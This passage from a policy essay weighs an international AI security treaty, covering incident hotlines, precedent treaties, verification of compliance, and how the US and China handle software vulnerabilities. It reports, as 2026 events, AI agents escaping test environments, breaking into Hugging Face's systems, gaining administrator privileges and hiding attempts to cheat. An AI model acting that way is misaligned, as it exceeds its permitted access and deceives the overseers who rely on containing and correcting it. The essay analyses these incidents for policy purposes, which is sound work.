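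A government could also use a channel to deceive. An attacker whose operation was discovered could call it an accident and gain a few hours while the other side hesitated. A government might send a false alert to learn from the reply how much the other side had detected. But governments can already lie through their embassies, and the recipient of a message can keep expelling the intruder while it checks the claim, without revealing what it has detected. The main danger is that officials might come to trust messages on the channel more than their own network logs.

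Regular use of a reporting channel offers some protection against deception. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. If one government has reported ten minor escapes and the other has confirmed each from its own records, the eleventh report is more credible than a first call during a crisis. A government could build up such a record in order to deceive later, but it would first have to admit ten real failures.

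The other government may also refuse to answer a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An agreed time limit for answering would let the caller distinguish a refusal from a delay, though it would not force anyone to answer.

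## The case against a treaty, and how comparable treaties have fared

Opponents of a treaty on AI security give four reasons, and few people hold all of them. Some think treaties take too long for a technology that changes every few months. Some think treaties restrain only the states that would have behaved well anyway. Others fear that governments will use loosely worded duties against critics and security researchers. Yann LeCun and those who agree with him think the break-ins of 2026 were engineering failures that better practice would prevent.

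Four existing agreements provide some evidence: the UN Convention against Cybercrime, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls on hacking tools.

### Slow treaties and fast technology

The legal scholar Gary Marchant has long written about the "pacing problem", the tendency of new technology to develop faster than the law. He prefers "soft law", such as standards and codes of conduct, because treaties take years to negotiate and must then be ratified.

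The UN Convention against Cybercrime fits his description. Russia proposed it in 2017. The General Assembly created a drafting committee in December 2019 and adopted the committee's text in December 2024. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the negotiations, in November 2022. Sixty-five states signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 (Global Issues, *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime*, 2025).

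The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. By October 2026 it had 95 signatories but only three ratifications, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Shortly after the ceremony, the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, had predicted that reaching forty "should not take long".

Three ratifications in a year has precedent. The Budapest Convention took from November 2001 to March 2004 to get the five it needed. The UN's drafters set a much higher threshold, but that need not cause a long delay. The UN Convention against Corruption collected the thirty ratifications it needed in under two years.

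How much a delay matters depends on the wording of a treaty's duties. The Budapest Convention's offence of entering a computer without permission predates smartphones and still describes most hacking. The UN convention has a similar offence, which covers only people who act "intentionally". When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, apparently no person had intended it. So nineteen months after its adoption, and before it had taken effect, the UN convention was already a poor fit for a new kind of intrusion.

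Advocates of a framework convention hope that protocols will be quicker to agree on than new treaties. The Budapest Convention's Second Protocol, on electronic evidence, is not encouraging. It opened for signature in May 2022 and needs five ratifications to enter into force. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) shows that by 2 June 2026 it had 48 signatories and four parties.

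### Who changes their behaviour

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states comply with most treaties because those treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. If 50 states ratify a rule that 45 of them already follow, compliance is 90% on the first day without any state having changed its behavior.

The law professor Jack Goldsmith raised a related doubt about cybersecurity treaties in 2011. He thought states would not trust each other's promises if nobody could verify them. A treaty would then burden a government that answers to courts and a free press more than one that does not.

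Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, favours careful planning for such agreements but acknowledges that little would bind their members. He considers an agreement between the NATO states and China to limit training computation, with no technical means of stopping a member that broke it. The great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, so the agreement might not restrain a determined government for long.

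The Budapest Convention partly supports the sceptics. It requires its parties to outlaw the same basic set of computer crimes, give their police powers to obtain electronic evidence, and keep a contact point open around the clock. It had 82 parties in June 2026, including the United States. But China, India and Russia have not joined and are unlikely to, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025). The convention therefore does not oblige Russian police to help American prosecutors, although many ransomware groups work from Russia.

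The convention has had more effect on countries that were willing to act but poorly equipped. Fourteen states have joined since December 2023, among them Benin, Cameroon, Fiji and Sierra Leone. Kiribati joined in 2024, and two years later it told the UN that its emergency response team was new. Such countries get training, a model for their laws, and foreign police officers they can call. The sceptics assume that states misbehave by choice, which is not the problem for a government that lacks laws or staff. Their argument still applies to rivals with capable intelligence services, the states a treaty on AI security most needs to restrain.

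The convention has most clearly succeeded in bringing national laws closer together and making joint investigations easier. A reduction in crime is much harder to show, because nobody knows how much crime there would have been without the convention.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI shows that a treaty can be binding and still require little. Article 12 calls on states to promote reliable AI systems, and Article 13 calls for controlled environments in which developers can test systems under official oversight. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, sees promise in the convention's cybersecurity provisions. Negotiators took about two years to write the convention, and the first ten parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, signed it in September 2024.

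But Article 12 mentions security only as something a state's measures could include, so a government could comply without setting any security requirement for AI companies. The convention also exempts national defence. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. As of mid-2025, nobody had ratified it. The Council's treaty register has the current count.

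### Duties that catch critics and researchers

Digital rights groups, technology companies and security researchers have made this argument most forcefully against the UN cybercrime convention. Article 7 of the official text, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025), requires each party to make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and "without right". A state may, but need not, limit the crime to people who break through a security measure or act with dishonest intent.

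Suppose a researcher notices that a hospital's web address ends in a patient number. She changes one digit, sees a stranger's record and reports the flaw. She entered the system on purpose and without permission, so a state that adopted the broad version of Article 7 could prosecute her. The same could happen to someone who tests a foreign company's chatbot for prompt injection without the company's consent.

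The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024), an American digital rights group, lists cases in which people got into trouble under similar national laws. Argentina prosecuted Joaquín Sorianello, a software developer who had exposed a flaw in election systems, although the government accepted that he meant no harm. In Canada, a 19-year-old was accused of unauthorised use for downloading public records from a government website. EFF asked the drafters to make malicious intent a required element of the offence and to explicitly exempt good-faith research.

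EFF was commenting on the May 2024 draft, but the final text still leaves the question of intent to each state. Two other articles give researchers some help. Article 11, on hacking tools, does not impose liability for "authorized testing", which protects a consultant the hospital has hired but not the researcher who found the flaw on her own. Article 53 suggests that states might recognise the contributions of security researchers, subject to conditions set by domestic law.

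The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the choices of the three states that have ratified. Azerbaijan took the narrow option, so it will punish only people who break through a security measure to obtain data or for another dishonest purpose. That is better for researchers, though someone who copies a few records to prove a flaw is real might still be at risk. Qatar and Vietnam entered no such limit.

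Opponents also object to the convention on broader human-rights grounds. States may use it to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes online criticism with five years in prison could ask other countries for evidence against its critics. Just Security, an American law journal, describes an unusually broad group of opponents, including the UN's human rights office. It also points out that key safeguards depend on national law and that the convention provides no way to monitor whether states respect human rights. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group that includes Microsoft and Meta, called the convention a "surveillance treaty".

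The UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which led the negotiations, replied that the agreement contains provisions to protect human rights and promotes legitimate research, according to TRT World. The office is right about the human rights provisions. Article 6 bars any reading of the convention that would permit the suppression of free expression, and Iran tried and failed to have the clause deleted. The office's defence is weaker on monitoring, because an abusive government is unlikely to admit that it is breaching Article 6. On research, Article 53 is only a suggestion to states.

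The convention is not in force, so nobody can yet say who is right about its effects. Access Now's *UN Cybercrime Convention* points out that governments have already used national laws with similar wording to harass security researchers and journalists. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, warned that countries with less developed laws may copy the convention's text. It also found that the provisions conflict with American policies that protect good-faith researchers from prosecution. The United States has not signed the convention, and in October 2025 the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing it.

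Some critics of the UN cybercrime convention still support a global treaty. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* calls one "both necessary and urgent" but says this convention does not solve the problem.

### How export controls caught defensive research

The Wassenaar Arrangement shows that drafters can harm researchers without meaning to. It is a group of 42 states, including the United States and Russia but not China, that agree on lists of sensitive goods. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the lists through its own export laws, usually by requiring a licence before a company can sell a listed item abroad.

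In December 2013 the members added controls related to "intrusion software", because European companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined it as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the products used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. In export law, technology includes technical knowledge.

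A demonstration that a flaw is real often meets the same definition. To convince a software maker, a researcher may write a short program that gets past the product's protections and makes it run instructions supplied from outside. If she explains to a company in another country how she built the program, she is exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Companies that test their customers' defences also use tools that create and deliver such programs. If China had applied this rule, the Alibaba engineer who sent Apache a working demonstration of the Log4j flaw would, on a strict reading, have needed a licence.

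The United States published a draft rule in 2015 and received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. That year HP pulled out of a contest in Japan that paid researchers for finding flaws in phones, because the rules were uncertain. The US government withdrew its draft and went back to the other members to renegotiate.

In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. They defined disclosure as reporting a flaw to those responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them. In the control on products, they replaced the wording about operating intrusion software with "command and control", and they excluded ordinary software updates. Products that create or deliver intrusion software remain on the list. A researcher can now send a demonstration of a flaw to the vendor without a licence,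 but she may still need one to send it to someone abroad who has no role in fixing the flaw or responding to an incident.

Sceptics can fairly say that a small group with yearly meetings and no ratification took four years to fix one definition, and that a treaty with a hundred parties could take much longer. But if the drafters of an AI treaty had to define an AI hacking tool, they could include the 2017 exemption from the start.

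### LeCun's objection

LeCun considers the recent break-ins "totally preventable", Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He thinks the agents did what their developers had asked, and blames test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He also thinks many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likewise said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

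This diagnosis has support inside the industry. *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI researcher's concern about a wide gap between cybersecurity experts and people who work on AI safety. The scientists who want an international body also blamed inadequate test environments, according to *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026). So the two sides mostly agree about what went wrong in July but disagree about what to do next.

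If an accident was preventable, that may be a reason to require prevention. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, agrees with LeCun that the fault lies with the developers. According to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she concludes that companies need enforceable duties, such as tests before release, incident reports and liability for foreseeable harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models entered other organisations' systems. This supports her conclusion, because it seems unlikely that four well-funded companies made similar mistakes through one-off carelessness alone.

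This still does not show that the duties should come from a treaty. All four companies are American, so Congress could bind them with one law. The Chinese government could do the same with Moonshot AI and Tencent. LeCun's argument is therefore more persuasive against a treaty than against regulation in general.

It may also become less accurate as models improve. According to Elbalad, the first brief by a UN-backed scientific panel on AI reviewed the OpenAI test. Some of the agents got around the test's restrictions, obtained administrator privileges and hid their attempts to cheat, which is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that they did exactly what they were asked to do. The panel also warned that agents are getting better at finding weaknesses in the measures that contain them. A laboratory can still disconnect a model from the internet, but it will find it harder to build a safe environment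 for a model that needs some outside access.

Another of LeCun's objections applies more directly to a treaty. According to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), he worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors, than about human extinction. A large laboratory can afford an annual security audit more easily than a start-up can, and governments would find it harder to correct a biased rule in a treaty than in a national law. LeCun has a stake in this, since he now runs a new AI company, AMI Labs.

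### Comparing the four agreements

| Agreement | Years to adoption | Parties | Major AI powers | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | 7, from proposal (2017–2024) | 3 of the 40 needed; 95 signatories (October 2026) | China has signed but not ratified; the United States has not signed | Arbitration, then the International Court of Justice; all three ratifying states have opted out |
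| Budapest Convention | About 4½, from the start of drafting (1997–2001) | 82 (June 2026) | The United States has joined; China has not | A committee of the parties reviews their practice; no compulsory court |
| Council of Europe AI convention | About 2, from the start of negotiations (2022–2024) | None in mid-2025 | The United States has signed; China has not | Periodic reports to the other parties |
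| Wassenaar controls on intrusion software | Added in a regular revision of the lists (2013); 4 more years to repair | 42 participating states | The United States takes part; China does not | National export laws only |

None of the four agreements has both the United States and China as full members. This should worry advocates of a treaty, but four cases are too few to establish a rule. Even if half of all such agreements eventually included both countries, four picked at random would all lack at least one of them about one time in sixteen. These four are also not a random sample, because they leave out proposals that never became agreements, which makes states look more willing to agree than they are. On the other hand, the two newest have had little time to gain members.

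The cases also provide more evidence about whether states sign treaties than about what those treaties achieve. An agreement that is not in force can't show whether states comply, let alone whether compliance improves security. The Wassenaar controls are the clearest example of the harm bad wording can do, and the Budapest Convention shows that a treaty can slowly spread laws and skills, but neither shows whether a security baseline for AI would work.

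Treaty advocates can answer the complaint that treaties are too slow with an example from nuclear safety. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. That summer, experts drafted a Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in about four weeks. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all signed it on 26 September, the first day states could do so, and it took effect on 27 October, six months after the accident. This is an encouraging precedent for a duty to report AI incidents, because rivals agreed to warn each other about accidents during the Cold War.

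But the negotiators had advantages. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The convention needed the consent of only three states to take effect. It also required little of governments, which had to report accidents at reactors and similar facilities but could choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

Other quickly negotiated treaties involved different compromises. After years of talks, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks in July 1963 to agree to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but only by leaving out underground tests. Governments concluded the ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, about fourteen months after Canada called for one, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

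These examples suggest that states can agree quickly on a narrow duty after a frightening event, particularly if a draft already exists. A duty to warn about an escaped AI agent is a good candidate for such an agreement, but a full security baseline is not. On the 1986 timetable, states would have been ready to sign a convention on AI incidents in December 2026, five months after the attack on Hugging Face. In November, the UN Secretary-General was still asking them to begin discussions.

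## Whether compliance could be checked

Jack Goldsmith's doubt about unverifiable promises applies more to some duties in an AI security treaty than to others. Some duties leave evidence in buildings, records and networks, but a government could break others without leaving anything for an outsider to find.

### What an outsider could observe

| Duty | What an outsider could observe | What could stay hidden |
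|---|---|---|
| Security baseline | Network connections, access lists, logs and test results at declared sites | Undeclared sites; changes between visits |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | The reports that arrive and the patches that follow | Flaws that the finder never reported |
| Notice of incidents | The notices sent; traces of an intruder on systems abroad | Escapes that no outside victim noticed |
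| Inspection | Whether the host let the inspectors in | Whatever the host moved before they came |
| Responsibility for damage | Whether a state answered a claim or paid | Who ran the system, if forensic attribution fails |

A security baseline is the easiest duty to audit, provided the operator has declared its data centre. The baseline might require developers to test cyber-capable models on machines with no internet connection and to let only named staff access the model weights. An inspector could then trace the cables, compare the list of names with the existing accounts, and ask for the logs from a date she chooses. A seal or camera can show whether anyone reconnected a cable after she left. She may still miss something, even with these checks.

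Inspectors would struggle to tell whether a government was keeping a software vulnerability secret. A government that has found a flaw in a popular browser may store it as a page of notes and a short program on one laptop, and inspectors could search a hundred offices without opening the right file. Examining the browser would not help, because its code is the same whether or not a government knows about the flaw. Even an inspector who found the flaw would not know who had found it earlier.

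Arms control treaties have usually been easier to verify than a treaty on AI systems would be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. No comparable method can detect a harmful outcome from an AI system in advance, and attempts to read a model's inner workings do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A baseline that regulates the model's surroundings, such as who has access to it, is therefore easier to verify than one that requires the model itself to be trustworthy.

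Cryptography offers a partial way to deal with secret vulnerabilities. *ExTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets states compare their stockpiles without revealing them. Each state describes every vulnerability in a standard form that gives the product, the type of weakness and the name of the faulty function. The states' computers then run a joint calculation, from which each state learns only which of its own entries at least one other state also holds. A flaw that two states know about is less useful to both, so they might agree to disclose it. In a test with settings chosen to represent five states with up to 500 vulnerabilities each, the calculation took about 31 minutes.

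ExTRUST compares only the vulnerabilities that states choose to submit. If a government holds 100 and submits 60, the system cannot detect the other 40. It could therefore help willing states reduce their stockpiles, but it could not verify compliance with a duty to disclose everything. It would also work poorly for flaws in AI models, since a model's susceptibility to prompt injection is not located in a named function.

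### Inspections that help an attacker

Even where there is something to inspect, a state may have good reasons to keep inspectors out. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when arming is so expensive. A state could dispel fears of cheating by letting inspectors look everywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help their own government attack. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

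Their model makes the need for deterrence precise. Leaving out the discount for future periods, a state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the state loses if the others find out. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying.

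Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10%. The right-hand side is then 4, so the state will comply if τ is at least 33%. If better tools raise λ to 15%, the minimum τ rises to about 59%. Now suppose that any monitoring with more than a 50% chance of detection would show the other side how to attack. An agreement is then possible when λ is 10%, with τ from 33% to 50%, but not when λ is 15%.

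In the model, a successful attempt to arm becomes known at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. The holder of a zero-day has an incentive to keep it secret, since revealing the flaw would lead to a patch. The model therefore probably understates how much monitoring a ban on secret vulnerabilities would need.

Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure the programmes had ended, the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count. They did not limit air and land forces, partly because Britain feared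 inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen.

Coe and Vaynman themselves expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because cyber weapons are neither large nor visibly different from their civilian counterparts. Defensive security is also hard to check, because proof that a system is secure can help someone attack it. To confirm that a laboratory protects its model weights, an inspector would want a diagram of its network, a list of unpatched machines, the names of staff with access, and the results of simulated attacks. Someone planning to steal the weights would want the same information, and the risk is greatest when the proof is detailed enough to convince a rival.

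Negotiators have sometimes found a way around this. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled for narrower access. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

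A similar arrangement for AI would let inspectors see the evidence on site but leave with only a pass or a fail. A fail would still be sensitive, because it would tell other governments which site was weak. As in coordinated disclosure, the inspectors could give the operator a fixed time to repair the fault before telling anyone else. This would delay reports of a deliberate violation of the treaty, but the delay may be acceptable to avoid revealing a weakness before it is fixed.

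A neutral agency could also keep the details from rival governments, but only if both sides trusted it and neither could infiltrate it. The CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Companies also have secrets to protect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes trial inspections of data centres, modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But it notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against verification of the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets.

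### Methods designed for rules on computing power

Two studies examine in detail how states could check each other's AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, describes six largely independent layers of verification for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for months. Governments or companies would declare their large data centres and what they use them for. Verifiers would check that the declarations were true and complete.

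| Layer | What it observes | What it assumes | How ready it is, according to Baker and colleagues | Use for security rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Signed records of what each chip computed | Nobody can tamper with the chip or extract its secret key | Existing chips are probably not secure enough | Some, for rules inside a computing cluster |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Both sides trust that the tap cannot spy or sabotage | Needs research and manufacturing | Some, for the same rules |
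| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signs of activity | Analysts can tell how much computing the readings represent | Technical problems remain unsolved | Very little |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Violations involve many people, and some will talk | Ready to use, with uncertain results | Wide |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some participants cannot lie convincingly | Simple and has precedents, with uncertain results | Wide |
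| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | The agency can get in, and others will believe it | Has precedents, with uncertain results | Wide, but intrusive |

The last column is partly a matter of judgement, because Baker and colleagues say they do not necessarily cover rules on the general cybersecurity of AI companies. They think chip features and network taps could help check security rules within a cluster, and that whistleblowers could reveal whether most employees follow security practices that affect their daily work. Power readings show roughly how hard the chips are working, but not whether a former employee can still log in.

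The technical layers are unfinished and would be expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The two sides could instead add network taps and sensors to existing machines, but each would have to take samples apart to check that the other had not hidden anything inside.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) organise *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* around three goals. They assume that the violator is a capable state willing to spend billions of dollars.

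- To locate AI chips, inspectors could visit declared data centres, count a random sample and install cameras. This is technically possible now but requires governments to grant access. Chips could also prove their location by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world, if nobody could extract their secret keys. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought sufficiently secure chips were at least two years away.
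- To check that known chips are not training a very large model, a verifier could rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Another method is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, which would leave enough capacity to answer users' questions but too little for efficient training across many groups. It needs physical access and monitoring, but probably only minor changes to existing equipment.
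- To confirm that a test was run on the right model, both sides could use a protected area of a chip that runs only software they have approved. A basic version was close to ready, although existing chips might not withstand a determined state.

Most of the mechanisms in the study needed years of research, and many would check things that a security treaty would not cover. Counting chips can show whether a country is able to train a very large model, but not whether a hospital has patched its servers, an AI office assistant obeys hidden instructions, or an intelligence agency is keeping a zero-day secret.

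Restricting the flow of data helps security more than its original purpose suggests. A narrow connection slows the theft of model weights, and a cluster with no outside connection meets the airgapping rule that the scientists proposed in October 2026. Inspectors could also use protected testing to try a set of prompt injection attacks on a model without seeing its weights. The British AI institute has already used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic, according to Baker and colleagues. However, the inspectors' results would cover only the attacks they tried, and Scholefield and colleagues note that nobody can anticipate every way in which a model might cause harm.

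Whistleblowers and interviews are the most broadly useful ways to check compliance, but they work best when many people know the secret. Training a frontier model takes a large workforce, so a government hiding a project would have to trust all of them to keep quiet. By contrast, perhaps five people know about a particular zero-day, and their job is to keep secrets.

### An audit of 200 sites

Inspectors would not have to visit every data centre. Suppose a country has declared 200 sites, 10 of them breach the baseline, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that the first site they choose is compliant is 190 out of 200. If it is, 189 of the remaining 199 are compliant, and so on until the twentieth choice. The chance that all 20 are compliant is

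190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34

The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore 1 − 0.34, or about 66%.

That result depends on several assumptions. If inspectors recognise a breach only half the time, because the operator has tidied up or the evidence is technical, the figure falls to about 40%. If only one site is in breach, the chance of visiting it is 10%. With 10 sites in breach, inspectors who visited 51 sites would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Four audits of 20 sites in a year, each with a new random sample, would have an almost 99% chance of doing so if the same 10 sites stayed in breach.

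None of this applies to undeclared sites. Suppose the government lists 200 compliant sites and leaves out 10 others that breach the baseline. Inspectors who choose from the list will find no breaches, even if they visit all 200 sites, so a perfect result does not make hidden sites any less likely.

Baker and colleagues reason that a verification scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will choose the method least likely to be detected. If audits have a 66% chance of catching breaches at declared sites, while intelligence and whistleblowers have a 15% chance of exposing a hidden one, a violator who can choose freely will use a hidden site and face a 15% chance of being caught, however much is spent on audits.

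Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and ask later where they are. This would help find a hidden data centre large enough to train a frontier model. It would be much less effective against a small site that ran a copied model on a few dozen older chips, but such a site could still launch an agent against another country's network.

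### What partial verification can support

An agreement does not need perfect verification. Coe and Vaynman cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that imperfect monitoring may be enough to support a deal, and that Iran might have found a more intrusive version too dangerous to accept. An AI agreement could similarly cover the commercial data centres where companies train and test frontier models, and leave out military and intelligence sites. This would exclude some of the most dangerous systems but cover the kind of test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

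States might accept more intrusion if they became more frightened. Finke says they accepted nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war would be an unacceptable danger. He also warns that it may be hard to produce evidence that every party to an AI agreement trusts, even when the rule is clear.

When an incident crosses a border, the affected government can check without inspectors whether notice was given. If an agent enters a foreign power company's network, the company has its own logs, and its government will know whether it received a warning. An escape that stays inside the laboratory is harder to discover, so checking compliance with a duty to report it would depend on audits of the laboratory's records and on employees willing to speak.

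Modest audits of declared sites can deter ordinary neglect if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a company saves $2 million by ignoring the baseline at one site until the next audit. If inspectors visit 20 of 200 sites, that site has a 10% chance of being inspected. If they always recognise a breach, any penalty above $20 million makes compliance cheaper on average. No workable penalty would deter a government from keeping a vulnerability secret if the chance of detection is close to zero, because even an enormous fine would then have almost no expected cost. A duty to disclose every known flaw would therefore depend on the government's own willingness to comply.

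## Whether states would give up vulnerabilities they can exploit

Governments have good reason not to disclose the vulnerabilities they find. In early September 2026, a suspected Chinese espionage group began exploiting a zero-day in VMware vCenter, which organisations use to manage their servers. VMware's owner, Broadcom, did not release a fix until more than two months later, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

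Governments face a dilemma because they and their rivals use the same products. Suppose an intelligence agency finds a flaw in a router used by a ministry in a rival state and by 40,000 businesses at home. If the agency tells the manufacturer, the patch will protect the ministry too. If it keeps quiet, the businesses stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. It also cannot secretly patch only the domestic routers, because anyone can study a published patch and work out what it corrects.

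Thieves can also steal a secret flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that the tool might have leaked. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

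### How the United States decides

The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh the interests, or "equities," that different agencies have in a flaw. The process covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. Officials developed it in 2008 and 2009, and the government published a detailed charter for it in November 2017.

1. An agency that learns of such a flaw notifies the secretariat, which the NSA runs. It describes the flaw and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret.
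2. The secretariat informs the other participants within one business day.
3. Any agency with an interest has five business days to agree or object. If it objects, the agencies have seven business days to look for a consensus.
4. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and votes if its members cannot agree. Ten departments and agencies sit on it, including Commerce, State, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA.
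5. An agency that loses the vote can contest the decision at a higher level. Otherwise the decision is final.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the vendor, preferably within seven business days. If the decision is to keep it, the board reconsiders the case every year.

The charter's defensive criteria are how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, whether others are likely to find it, and whether users would install a patch. The board also considers the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, and whether the agency could get the same result another way. Finally, it considers relations with companies and foreign partners.

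The exceptions, which concern agreements with partners and sensitive operations, are harder to assess because the government classifies their details. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to open the iPhone of a gunman in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method without the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid the review process through the terms of its contracts.

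The results are only partly public. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws in its internal review, but the remaining 9% may have included the most useful ones. According to a later government report, which the journalist Kim Zetter described in 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept secret after an earlier review. The report did not include the number still secret.

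Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, has a similar process, and an independent commissioner has overseen it since 2022. A government can therefore let an outsider check such decisions without publishing the flaws, although the commissioner answers to Britain, not to other states.

### China's rules and where the reports go

China has not published a comparable procedure for flaws that its own agencies find. Its 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities in network products cover companies, researchers and the platforms that collect reports. The Cyberspace Administration coordinates supervision, and the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security also have roles, according to a summary by two lawyers, Duan and Xie (2021).

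Article 7 of China's vulnerability disclosure rules requires vendors to report flaws to the government within two days, as The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* explains. Article 6, which HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* quotes, encourages other organisations and individuals to report flaws to the product's provider. Popular accounts often make the rules sound broader than this. For example, Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) reports that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government.

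Article 4 causes similar confusion. It bans "illegally" collecting, selling or publishing information about vulnerabilities, according to the translation in The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021). The Record's summary leaves out "illegally" and so describes a broader ban, which would outlaw most security research.

The rules on sharing are still strict. A researcher may tell a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its product but may not give unpublished details to other organisations or individuals abroad, which would rule out asking a foreign coordination centre for help. Reporting platforms generally cannot publish a flaw before a fix exists, and they need government approval to publish during important events, according to the law firm Garrigues. A supplier that fails to repair or report a flaw faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000).

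In practice, the pressure to report flaws also falls on companies that did not make the software. After the Log4j flaw became public, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

Critics suspect that the ministry's early knowledge helps Chinese spies. Lawfare says the rules effectively support stockpiling flaws for offensive operations. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin del Rosso traced how the ministry shares reports from its database with other bodies, including some linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that China-based groups' increased use of zero-days probably reflected the first full year of the rules.

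This is good evidence that intelligence officers can get the reports, but weaker evidence that they use them, because neither publication follows a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. The rise Microsoft saw could also have come from better detection or a larger Chinese hacking programme. Outsiders may never settle the question without Chinese records or a defector.

### What each government would have to change

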